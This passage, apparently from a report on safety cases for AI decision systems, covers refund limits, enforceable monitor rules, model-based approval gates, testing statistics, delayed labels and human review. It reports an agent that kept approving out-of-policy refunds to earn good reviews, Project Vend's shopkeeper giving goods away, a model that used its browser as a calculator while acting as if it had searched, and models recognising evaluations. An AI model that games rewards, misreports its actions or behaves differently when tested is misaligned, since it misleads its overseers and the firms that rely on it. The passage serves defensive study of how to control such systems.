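Suppose the gate blocks any refund above $100 and checks nothing else. Customers discover that a certain complaint always works, and in one day the agent pays 500 refunds of $100 each. The gate allows them all, and the shop loses $50,000. The $100 limit may not stop a single large claim either, because the agent could pay $450 as five refunds of $90.

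The gate therefore has to keep a running total. Let $S$ be the amount already paid that day and $a$ the next refund, both in dollars. The gate allows the refund only if

$$a \le 100 \quad\text{and}\quad S + a \le 2000,$$

and then replaces $S$ with $S + a$. The total starts at zero and grows only when the result stays within the limit, so it can never exceed the limit, whatever the model requests.

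With this rule, the gate would allow only 20 of the 500 refunds. The shop can now claim that the agent pays out at most $2,000 a day in refunds. This is a guarantee in the same sense as the lender's 40% rule. It depends on the gate tracking the total correctly, which can fail in several ways.

| Fault | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two $40 requests arrive together when the total is $1,950 | Both pass, and the shop pays $2,030 | Check and update the total in one indivisible step |
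| Ten copies of the agent keep separate totals | The shop can pay $20,000 | Keep one shared total |
| The limit resets at midnight | The shop can pay $4,000 within minutes | Count the past 24 hours |
| The agent keeps the total in its own memory | A restart can set it back to zero | Store the total outside the agent |
| The payment service doesn't answer | A refund may go through uncounted | Count the refund until the service confirms that it failed |

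The shop also has to choose the limit. If it pays about $1,200 in refunds on a busy day, a $2,000 limit leaves some room. But a faulty batch of kettles could produce $5,000 of valid claims in a morning, and most of those customers would have to wait for an employee. A few dishonest customers could use up the limit early and delay everyone else. Separate limits for each customer and each order would reduce that risk, and the order limit would also stop the agent from refunding more than the customer paid.

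A daily limit does little to contain losses that build up over weeks. If nobody notices the problem for three weeks, the shop can lose $42,000 without exceeding $2,000 a day. It could add a monthly limit, or have an employee look into any week when refunds rise well above normal.

### Losses without a forbidden step

In February 2026, a cryptocurrency trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away all its holdings of one token. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports that the agent sent a social media user tokens worth about $250,000 at the time, 1,000 times the intended amount. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) puts the value at $441,000 and adds that the user had asked for a small sum for his uncle's medical treatment.

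Accounts of the cause also differ. Sikder attributes the transfer to a software bug. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal, a crash erased the agent's record of its balance but left its wallet intact, and the agent then mistook its entire holding for a recent purchase. In either case, a limit outside the agent would have stopped the transfer. If the agent meant to send a thousandth of its holding and sent all of it, a cap of 1% of the holding per transfer would have blocked the mistake while still allowing the intended gift. Checking the argument's type would not have helped, because 52 million is a valid number of tokens.

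The owner usually bears such a loss. *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), an article by the consumer finance publisher Finder carried by K99.1FM, uses the same transfer to warn that the user is responsible.

Another case closely resembles the refund example, though the evidence is weaker. Todd's *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* retells a CNBC report about a customer service agent that approved a refund outside company policy. The customer left a positive review, and the agent, which was supposed to earn good reviews, kept approving such refunds for weeks. Future Humanism attributes the discovery to IBM. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither names the company. If they are accurate, the agent could issue refunds that the written policy did not allow, and it needed no new permission to keep issuing them.

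#### A shop that gave things away

*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) is the best record of this kind of failure. The model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It could search the web, message customers, request restocking and change the prices at the checkout. Employees talked it into issuing many discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also priced metal cubes without checking what they cost, and the shop's value fell most when the model bought a lot of them to sell for less than it had paid.

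The OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos* (2025) classifies the episode as an AI incident because of the direct financial loss. The agent didn't need to misuse its access to cause that loss, since setting prices was its job. A simple rule against pricing below cost would have blocked the sales at a loss, but the shop could still have bought stock nobody wanted.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes an attempt to limit an agent's discounts and giveaways by adding a second agent as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. These gave up the whole price of an item, while a discount gave up only part of it. Anthropic doesn't report the amounts, so the total given away may have risen or fallen. A firm that limits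 only discounts could see the same shift, so the limit should cover discounts, refunds, credits and free goods together.

The manager also granted about eight times as many requests for generous treatment of customers as it refused, though it refused more than a hundred. Anthropic notes that the manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. Making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than the manager did. The agents also could not pay suppliers, so a person had to check every purchase.

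### What a gate can enforce

A gate cannot enforce some requirements, however well it is built. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes which rules a program can enforce if it can only monitor another program's steps and stop that program before a bad one. Such a monitor has a record of past steps but no information about future steps or what would have happened in other circumstances.

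Let $\sigma$ be a complete run, $\tau$ the beginning of a run, and $P$ the test that a run must pass. A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. First, $P$ must judge each run by itself, without comparing it with others. Second, a run that has broken the rule must not be able to make up for it later:

$$\lnot P(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall \sigma:\; \lnot P(\tau\sigma).$$

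Third, every violation must show up after a finite number of steps, where $\sigma[..i]$ means the first $i$ steps of the run:

$$\lnot P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i:\; \lnot P(\sigma[..i]).$$

Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties. The term is narrower than "safety" in a safety case, and means only that a specified bad thing never happens. "No refund above $100" is a safety property because any larger refund breaks the rule, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation.

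| Requirement for the complaint agent | Can a gate enforce it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $100 | Yes | The gate can refuse the request |
| At most $2,000 in 24 hours | Yes | It can store recent amounts and add them up |
| No message to outsiders after reading a customer's file | Yes | It can store whether the agent has opened a file |
| Every valid claim ends in a refund | No | It can't take the missing step |
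| Every customer gets an answer within 14 days | No | It can't stop the clock |
| Identical claims get identical results | No | The rule compares different runs |

Schneider illustrates the fourth row with a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can forbid the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can obey by doing nothing. Similarly, the complaint agent could stay within every limit and never pay a valid claim.

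The 14-day deadline is harder to classify. It meets all three conditions, since the violation becomes clear at a definite moment. But the shop can miss the deadline even if the agent is stopped, so the gate has no step to block. The shop needs a separate timer that hands unanswered cases to an employee before the deadline.

Engineers can sometimes reword a requirement so that a gate can enforce it. "Every refund is followed by a log entry" fails the second condition because the entry could still arrive later. "No refund without an earlier log entry" meets that condition and also helps keep the trace complete. However, letting the agent try again doesn't let the gate enforce more rules. Schneider shows that a monitor that can also report a violation to the program, so that the program can choose another step, enforces no more rules than one that simply stops the program.

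Even an enforceable rule works only if its terms cover every relevant action. A rule against sending messages must cover every way of sending one, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in the system. In the shop, the definition of "refund" must include store credit and replacement goods, or the agent can give those away without limit. The gate must also check every such request, and the agent must be unable to change the stored total.

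#### Equal treatment

Suppose two customers each report a cracked kettle, and the agent refunds one and refuses the other. A gate that checks one run at a time allows both decisions. Schneider finds the same difficulty with leaks of secret information, because whether a public value reveals a secret depends on what that value would have been in other possible runs.

The shop could give the gate a record of past cases and have it hold back any refusal that contradicts an earlier decision on an identical complaint. This would catch some inconsistencies, but few complaints are identical. The record also can't show how the agent would have treated the same customer under a different name.

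A stricter rule for each run can sometimes do better. The gate could stop the agent from closing any case about a cracked item unless the refund equals the price paid. Two customers with cracked kettles could then not end up with different amounts, although a case might stay open until an employee deals with it. Schneider notes that systems that prevent information leaks also rely on rules stricter than the actual requirement. But the stricter rule takes away the agent's judgement, which may be why the shop wanted an agent.

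Adding rules never breaks a safety property. Several gates in a row enforce all their rules, so a firm can write and check each one separately. A gate that refuses everything satisfies every rule of this kind but is useless, so a firm also has to measure how much work the agent still completes.

### When another model acts as the gate

Ordinary code can check whether a refund exceeds $100, but it can't easily tell whether a customer has explained why a parcel arrived damaged. Some firms therefore ask a second model to approve each action. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian tested these approval gates in a simulated bank, where an agent used bank policy documents to answer a simulated customer.

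The study compared three arrangements, all with structural checks, written in code, that confirmed a request had usable arguments and a relevant policy was present. The first used only these checks. The second also asked the agent's own model, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, whether to allow, review or block each change to the bank's records. The third asked Jev instead, a commercial service that chooses from fixed categories and gives a probability for each.

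Khatchadourian scheduled 1,080 episodes across the main test and two smaller ones, and 1,033 had a known outcome. The main test had 90 tasks, each attempted three times under each arrangement.

| Arrangement, main test | Tasks completed | Known outcomes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural checks only | 121 | 260 | 47% |
| Plus the agent's own model as gate | 81 | 263 | 31% |
| Plus Jev as gate | 70 | 263 | 27% |

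The missing outcomes can't change this order, because the second arrangement would have reached 88 even if all seven of its unknown episodes had succeeded. The agent also completed the most tasks with structural checks alone in both smaller tests, one with Gemini as the agent's model and the other with a search engine in place of preselected documents.

Many of the requests were refused because their accompanying records exceeded 90,000 bytes, a limit the software applied before either gate model received them. This affected 259 of 916 requests with the agent's own model as gate and 222 of 864 with Jev. After a refusal, the agent could make two more proposals, and a third refusal ended the episode. The size limit caused all three refusals in 67 of the 71 episodes that ended this way with the agent's own model as gate, and in 57 of the 108 with Jev.

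Only 70% to 74% of all proposed changes received a valid decision, although more than 98% of the answers the gate models returned were valid. Reporting on those answers alone would have hidden this gap. A firm should therefore count every request that needed a decision, including those that never reached the model.

#### Did the gates make the agent safer?

The main test can't show whether the gates were right to stop some of the lost work, because no independent expert judged which actions complied with the bank's policy. Khatchadourian ran a separate test on 108 constructed situations with known answers. In one group, a referral offer ended on 15 September 2025. The correct answer was "allow" on 13 September, "block" on 17 September and "review" if the current date was unavailable. Each gate judged every situation three times, and the table leaves out the few unusable answers.

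| Proposed action | Approved by DeepSeek | Approved by Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 106 of 106 | 67 of 107 |
| Evidence missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
| Forbidden | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |

Jev approved none of the forbidden actions, but it also blocked or held back more than a third of the permitted ones and approved a third of the actions with missing evidence. Although it was the more consistent gate, it gave the same wrong answer all three times in 46 situations, compared with nine for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was much more accurate but still approved two forbidden actions. Neither result supports a claim that forbidden actions never get through.

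The bank and its customers were simulated, and missing outcomes prevented the statistical tests that Khatchadourian had planned. The two gates differed in several ways besides the model, so the comparison doesn't show what caused their results to differ. Both gates checked only changes to records, so they could not stop the agent from revealing private information in a message. Khatchadourian saw interim results during data collection, and nobody else can check the calculations because Khatchadourian has not released the banking data. The study supports the claim that these gates prevented useful work more strongly than the claim that all model-based gates do.

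In the second test, Khatchadourian determined the correct answers with a program that compared dates, names and amounts. The same program could have served as the gate for those 108 situations and made no errors by the test's own standard. A firm can therefore write a code check for every condition it can state precisely, and use a model only for the rest. The running total should apply to anything the model approves, so that a mistaken approval costs at most what is left of the day's limit.

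## How much testing can replace proof

The lender proved its 40% rule by checking every case, and the shop proved its $2,000 daily limit from the way the gate adds up refunds. Neither proof shows that a decision within the limits is a good one. If nobody can list the cases, a safety case can only give an error rate, such as "with 95% confidence, release 31 gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions wrong on cases like last month's". More tests can support a lower rate, but they don't help if live cases stop resembling last month's or the firm replaces release 31.

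### The rule of three

If a system fails on a share $p$ of cases, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean result, the tester looks for the largest $p$ that would still produce one 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the upper limit is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

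| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at a million decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A run of 3,000 tests without a failure can't rule out 1,000 failures a day, though the true number may be far lower, or zero. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.16%.

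The calculation also assumes that the firm tested only one version. A team may reword a prompt 20 times and keep whichever version passes. If each version has a true failure rate of 0.1% and is tested on 3,000 new cases, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes every test. The chosen version therefore needs another test on cases the team didn't use to choose it.

### The limits that engineers found in 1993

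Aircraft regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to show similar reliability by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

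Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

The system therefore has an even chance of running another $t_0$ hours without failure. The same formula applies to decisions. After 3,000 tests without failure, the system has an even chance of getting all of its next 3,000 decisions right. At a million decisions a day, it makes that many in just over four minutes, and its chance of completing the first day without a failure is about 0.3%.

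Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while testing time increased almost 12-fold. A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, so the count of failure-free tests has to restart after each repair.

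Voting among separately written programs could be much more reliable if the programs failed independently. If three programs each failed on one input in a million, two of them would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle.

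The same problem arises when one model checks another. If each misses 1% of frauds and their errors are independent, 0.01% of frauds get past both. If the second model misses 30% of the frauds that got past the first, 0.3% get past both. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) warns that safeguards built on the same language model may all fail at once.

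#### Are loans easier to test than aircraft?

Butler and Finelli accept that testing can be practical for a system that receives inputs slowly, if engineers can run the tests quickly. With one input a day and tests that take a tenth of a second, the million years of testing they calculated shrinks to 1.32 years. A lender with 1,000 applications a day would need about 1.1 million tests without an error to claim at most one wrong decision a year, and a computer could run them in about 30 hours.

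But someone has to know the right decision in every test. Determining these decisions at five minutes a case would take experts about 90,000 hours. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) makes a similar point about simulation. Engineers can now run far more tests than in 1993, so the main doubts are about whether the test equipment and the expected decisions are correct.

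### Evidence from outside the tests

Littlewood and Strigini show that a firm's good record with earlier systems adds little assurance about the next one. If $n$ out of $n$ earlier projects succeeded, and the observer knew nothing beforehand, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten good models in a row, this chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the eleventh is bad. Even that figure depends on the new system resembling the old ones, which is hard to justify when a lender moves from a scorecard to an agent.

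A more useful reply is to require less of the complex part. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting critical functions into separate, simple subsystems. They also cite British nuclear guidance that forbids assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so other safeguards must provide any additional reliability. The shop's gate is such a safeguard for its complaint agent, so the tests don't have to show that the agent never overpays. They might only need to show that it wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of valid claims, which takes 300 tests without a failure.

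The third reply is to release the system gradually and learn from its use. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could start with a less strict requirement, if people openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence its owner can afford to collect, and they reject the common reading that they had set a fixed number for it.

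### Four assumptions, five architectures

The rule of three applies only when the test cases are independent and resemble real ones, the system stays unchanged, and each case has a known right answer. These conditions become harder to meet with each step from fixed rules toward agents.

| System | Independent cases | Cases like real ones | Unchanged system | Known right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
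| Rule engine | Not needed if the lender checks every case | Not needed | Yes, for a frozen version | Yes, from the written rules |
| Hybrid, credit | Mostly | Only for applicants like those it accepted | Until retraining | Months or years late, and never for refusals |
| Streaming, fraud | Doubtful, since one gang makes many payments | Until thieves change their methods | No, features change constantly | Weeks or months late |
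| Language model, moderation | Doubtful, since users copy each other's posts | Until users find new wording | Only if the supplier changes nothing | Reviewers disagree |
| Agent | Not within a run, since each step affects the next | Doubtful if the model recognises tests | Only if tools and data stay the same too | Someone has to judge the path as well |

A platform that runs 300 posts through its model ten times each gets 3,000 results. If the model always gives the same verdict on the same post, the platform has tested only 300 cases, so finding no errors supports an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, not 0.1%. Repeated runs measure how consistent the verdicts are, but only new posts add evidence about accuracy.

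How much a clean test record shows about an agent depends on what happens after the agent fails an attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent just before each one. In one example with four milestones, the agent fails all ten attempts at each. The evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The record supports this for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress. A shop testing whether a fraudster could lead its agent through four steps to a forbidden refund would face the same difference, depending on whether a refused customer has to start a new conversation or can continue the old one.

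The calculation also assumes that no step is easier in real use than in the test, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that the tests don't check this. If a leaked password makes both steps of a two-step fraud succeed in the same 1% of cases, the fraud succeeds 1% of the time, but multiplying the two rates would give 0.01%.

### Missing and late answers

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that arrive late from labels missing because of the system's decision. If the delay is unrelated to the decision or the outcome, the firm gets an unbiased estimate for an earlier period. If the decision determines which labels exist, the estimate is biased and waiting won't correct it.

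#### Fraud

Customers may take weeks to notice and report a fraud, so a count of fraud among recent payments is never final. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the gap between a decision and its label the blind period, and estimates that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) measured reporting delays for payments made in April and May from records extracted on 26 October, so its percentages leave out any reports that arrived later. Delay also distorts the count of false alarms. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) found that many flagged accounts missing from the list of known fraudsters were banned in later cases. Labels covered only 14.5% of KONTOGRAPH's simulated data.

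Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that old labels alone can't put an upper limit on today's risk. Two firms could have identical records up to this morning, even if the recently approved payments that still have no label are all honest at one firm and all fraudulent at the other. No calculation on the records could tell the firms apart.

A firm therefore has to assume something about how quickly risk can change. Deng's method sends a random sample of payments to investigators, including payments that the system would have handled alone. It then adds an allowance for the age of the results:

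$$\text{limit from audits} + (\text{assumed change per month} \times \text{average age}) \le \text{permitted risk}.$$

Suppose a firm permits fraud in up to 0.5% of automatically approved payments in a given score range, and 1,000 random audits find none, which puts the estimated upper limit on the fraud rate at 0.3%. If the firm assumes that this rate rises by at most 0.05 percentage points a month, the audits support automatic approval for four months. After that, payments in that score range go back to human reviewers until new audits come in. The weak point is the assumed rate of change, because the firm has to choose it before seeing the results and the data can't confirm it.

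Audits also take reviewers' time that automation was supposed to save. Deng tested the method on three financial datasets, with simulated audits and no allowance for change, and it automated 67% to 84% of decisions. Reviewers still had to examine 24% to 46% of all cases, including audits. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many eventually increased the reviewers' workload.

#### Refused loans

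An investigator can phone a cardholder and ask whether a blocked payment was genuine. The lender has no similar way to find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and the repayment records of those it accepted are poor evidence of this.

The lender can get direct evidence only by approving some applicants it would normally refuse. It might randomly choose 300 people just beyond the cut-off and give them small loans, with the 40% rule still in force. If 36 of them default, the rate for that group is probably between 9% and 16%. The experiment costs money and may put some borrowers into debt they can't manage, so the lender can't extend it to applicants far beyond the cut-off. The lender's safety case should list the error rate for those applicants as unknown.

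#### Moderation errors that nobody appeals

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 200 users appeal and 100 of them win. Then at least 1% of the removals were wrong. If the platform has no information about the 9,800 removals that nobody challenged, the true figure could be as high as 99%. Users who don't appeal may have accepted the decision, given up or never seen the notice.

A random check narrows the range quickly. If reviewers examine 300 of the unchallenged removals and find no mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% for the error rate among them, and about 2% for the total. The platform needs another sample for posts that it wrongly left up, since their authors have no reason to complain. Both samples depend on the reviewers' judgement. If reviewers overlook a fifth of errors, the limit from 300 clean reviews rises to 1.25%. If they all misread the same kind of joke,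 the sample can't measure the error rate for such jokes.

### Tests that models recognise

A language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

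Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test, but not whether they behave differently in one. Evidence that recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) altered the internal activity associated with test awareness and found that safety behaviour changed, though differently from model to model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

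If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more recognisable tests doesn't help. Three thousand tests without a failure would put an upper bound on the failure rate in such tests, but the rate with real customers would remain unknown. A model could easily recognise invented loan applications with round incomes and names like "Test Applicant 7" as tests.

Tests built from real conversations are much harder for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from tests. It said yes for 99% to 100% of the records from conventional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of past conversations in which the model had written a new reply. The clues were often simple, such as a question phrased like an exam.

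### When old evidence expires

| Change | Effect on earlier test results | What the firm can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | They no longer measure the live system | Test cases and right answers |
| New prompt wording | The same, even if the meaning is unchanged | Test cases, and right answers if the policy is unchanged |
| New or altered tool | They no longer cover any run that could use it | Proofs about the gate, if the gate checks the new tool |
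| New threshold | The scores stand but some decisions change | Stored scores, and outcomes where the firm knows them |
| No change by the firm | They lose value as customers and fraudsters change | All of it, with an allowance for age |

A threshold change, which seems the most harmless kind, can be checked against past records only if they include outcomes for the cases it affects. If the payment firm raises its review threshold from 0.75 to 0.80, it can look up what reviewers found when they examined payments in that range. But if the lender raises its refusal threshold from 0.90 to 0.95, it will approve applicants it used to refuse, and it has no record of whether such people repay.

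After a change to the model or prompt, the firm doesn't have to start from nothing. The new version can make a wrong decision only where the old one was also wrong or where the two versions differ, so

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + d,$$

where $d$ is the share of cases on which they decide differently. Measuring $d$ takes no right answers. If the old version has a limit of 0.1% and the two agree on 3,000 new cases, the new version has a limit of about 0.2%, though with 90% confidence, because either limit could be wrong. If they disagree on 80 cases, experts can judge those 80 instead of all 3,000. The old limit must still be current, and for an agent "the same decision" has to include every message and payment along the way.

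### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the new version receives live cases but its decisions have no effect. The firm gets realistic cases and an up-to-date value of $d$. At a million decisions a day, it collects 3,000 cases in minutes, but the shadow run should last at least several weeks to include weekends, paydays and busy periods.

An agent is harder to run this way. As in a replay, the shop has to simulate the payment tool. If the shadow agent asks a customer for a photo, the customer never sees the request, so can't answer it.

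Williams and colleagues tried something close to shadow running on about 1.3 million past ChatGPT conversations. They kept each conversation up to a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After the release, they compared these forecasts with the rates in real use, and most were within a factor of two to five. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the method usually predicted the direction of the change, and did so much more often than tests built from difficult prompts. But overall it did not beat the simple forecast that nothing would change.

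The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. In 35 of every 100,000 replies, rather than the predicted 1.7, the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including the tools. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. In a separate test on coding agents, they gave the tool simulator the original files and past tool responses. Another model then mistook the simulated run for the real one about half the time, compared with 12% without these aids.

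A staged release lets the new version make real decisions for a small, randomly chosen share of cases. If a firm makes a million decisions a day and the new version handles 1% of them, a failure rate of 0.1% harms ten people a day instead of 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini's formula suggests how fast to expand. After ten days at 1%, the new version has made 100,000 decisions. If none caused a serious failure and the firm has no other evidence, the chance of getting through the first day of full use without a serious failure is only 9%. If each stage instead handles about as many decisions as all the earlier stages together, the chance of completing each one without a serious failure is about even.

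The length of a stage should also depend on how long confirmed outcomes take to arrive. If fraud reports take two months and the firm expands the release every week, the system will be in full use before the firm has learned anything about fraud from the first stage. The firm can use quick signals, such as complaints and blocked requests, to stop a release, but it should wait for confirmed outcomes before expanding one.

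These methods will usually miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million decisions has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million shadow cases. If such a failure could ruin the firm or a customer, the safety case needs a gate that prevents it.

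## When human review still counts as a safeguard

When proof and testing can't rule out every wrong decision, firms often give an employee the power to stop one. A bank might let its agent investigate each fraud alert and recommend "dismiss", "investigate" or "escalate", but have a person confirm the recommendation. The bank can measure whether that person prevents any harm, which it can't infer just from her having an approval button and the chance to use it.

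### Four conditions and a test for each

In draft guidance from June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets standards for financial regulators worldwide, calls oversight meaningful if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. For a safety case, this definition is more useful when split into four conditions that the bank can test.

| The reviewer must | Test | Warning sign |
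|---|---|---|
| See the relevant facts | Show an expert the reviewer's screen for past cases that went wrong | The expert can't find the error either |
| Have enough time | Compare the time a careful review takes with the time staff spend on a busy day | Staff spend far less |
| Be free to disagree | Follow overrides through to the final outcome and to staff appraisals | Managers undo them, or count the extra minutes against the reviewer |
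| Be right often enough when the system is wrong | Mix in cases with a recommendation known to be wrong | Reviewers approve them |

A diligent reviewer can still fail the first test. If stale data has lowered a payment's score, she has no reason to object unless her screen shows how old each feature is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks that reviewers be able to see the model's confidence, main reasons and limits when they decide. It also asks that overriding the model not harm reviewers' careers where managers measure how many cases people finish.

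A low override rate is hard to interpret, because reviewers who never disagree may have an excellent system or may not be reading. The FSB suggests investigating anyone who consistently approves an agent's recommendations. Planting errors among the cases can show whether reviewers are catching mistakes. If they catch all 30 planted errors, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their miss rate at about 10%. The planted cases must look ordinary, and the software must prevent them from affecting real customers. They should also be rare, since people who expect an error in every tenth case will probably read more carefully than usual.

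The bank can also measure how much a recommendation influences its reviewers. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), people acting as loan officers rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw a model's prediction and could revise their rating. If the bank tried this on a sample of alerts, it could count how often reviewers abandoned a correct first answer after seeing a wrong recommendation.

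Catching errors is only half of the fourth condition, because reviewers also reverse correct decisions. Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that reviewers correct, and $w$ the share of right recommendations that they wrongly reverse. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)\,w.$$

Suppose the agent gets 10 of 200 alerts wrong. Reviewers correct six of them but wrongly reverse 10 of the other 190, leaving the bank with 14 wrong decisions instead of 10. Review reduces errors only if reviewers wrongly reverse fewer than six, or about 3%, of the 190 right recommendations. The bank might still accept the extra errors if a missed fraud costs far more than a needless investigation, but then it should say so in the safety case.

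These tests need cases with a known right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that questions of fairness often don't have one. A hiring system's supplier may use one statistical definition of fairness while discrimination law depends on context, so it is hard to tell whether the system has unduly influenced a reviewer. Planted errors are therefore better for testing whether reviewers catch a misread bank statement than for testing their borderline judgements about who deserves credit.

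### Two hundred alerts a day

At 20 minutes each, 200 alerts take about 67 hours. That would occupy more than eight people for eight hours each without a break. If meetings, training and rest leave six hours a day for casework, the bank needs more than eleven people.

Those 20 minutes might be enough for a score, a few features and the customer's recent payments. An agent adds its trace, which could include a dozen tool responses, several near-matches from a sanctions list and the model's notes on each. Suppose this comes to 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading takes 40 minutes, and with the original 20 minutes for weighing the evidence, each alert takes an hour. The bank now needs 200 hours of review a day, or 25 people. If it keeps eight, they have about 19 minutes per alert, and even if they spend all of it reading, they get through less than half of each trace.

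Court reviewers can have far too little time for the checks they must make. If someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can grant the creditor a default judgment after checking the paperwork. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where staff review as many as 30,000 such requests a year. Its attorneys average four minutes per case to verify over a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages, which is about four seconds a page. The researchers' trained assistants took 14 minutes per case. At that pace, 30,000 cases would take about 7,000 hours a year instead of 2,000.

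In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on the grounds the researchers studied, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Some, for example, lacked essential evidence or involved claims too old to sue over. An employee had checked each of those files before the court acted, so the safeguard of human review was formally in place.

The bank could save time by showing reviewers the agent's own summary, but the summary might not reveal that the agent had searched for the wrong name.

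### Following bad advice and overriding good advice

Reviewers can follow a system too readily or not enough, and an experiment on lending and hiring found signs of both. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each banker chose one borrower from each of 12 pairs. The borrowers were real people who had earlier received 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had returned.

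A third of the professionals decided without a model. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, since people followed the two models about equally often. Without a model, the professionals favoured women. They showed no gender preference with the fair model and favoured men with the generic one, which also made them discriminate against Italians.

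Yet participants didn't follow either model closely. Even when the recommendation clearly favored one candidate, they picked that candidate only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation, and on average the groups with a model earned no more than the group without one. Participants' preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices just as much with a model as without. In its summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

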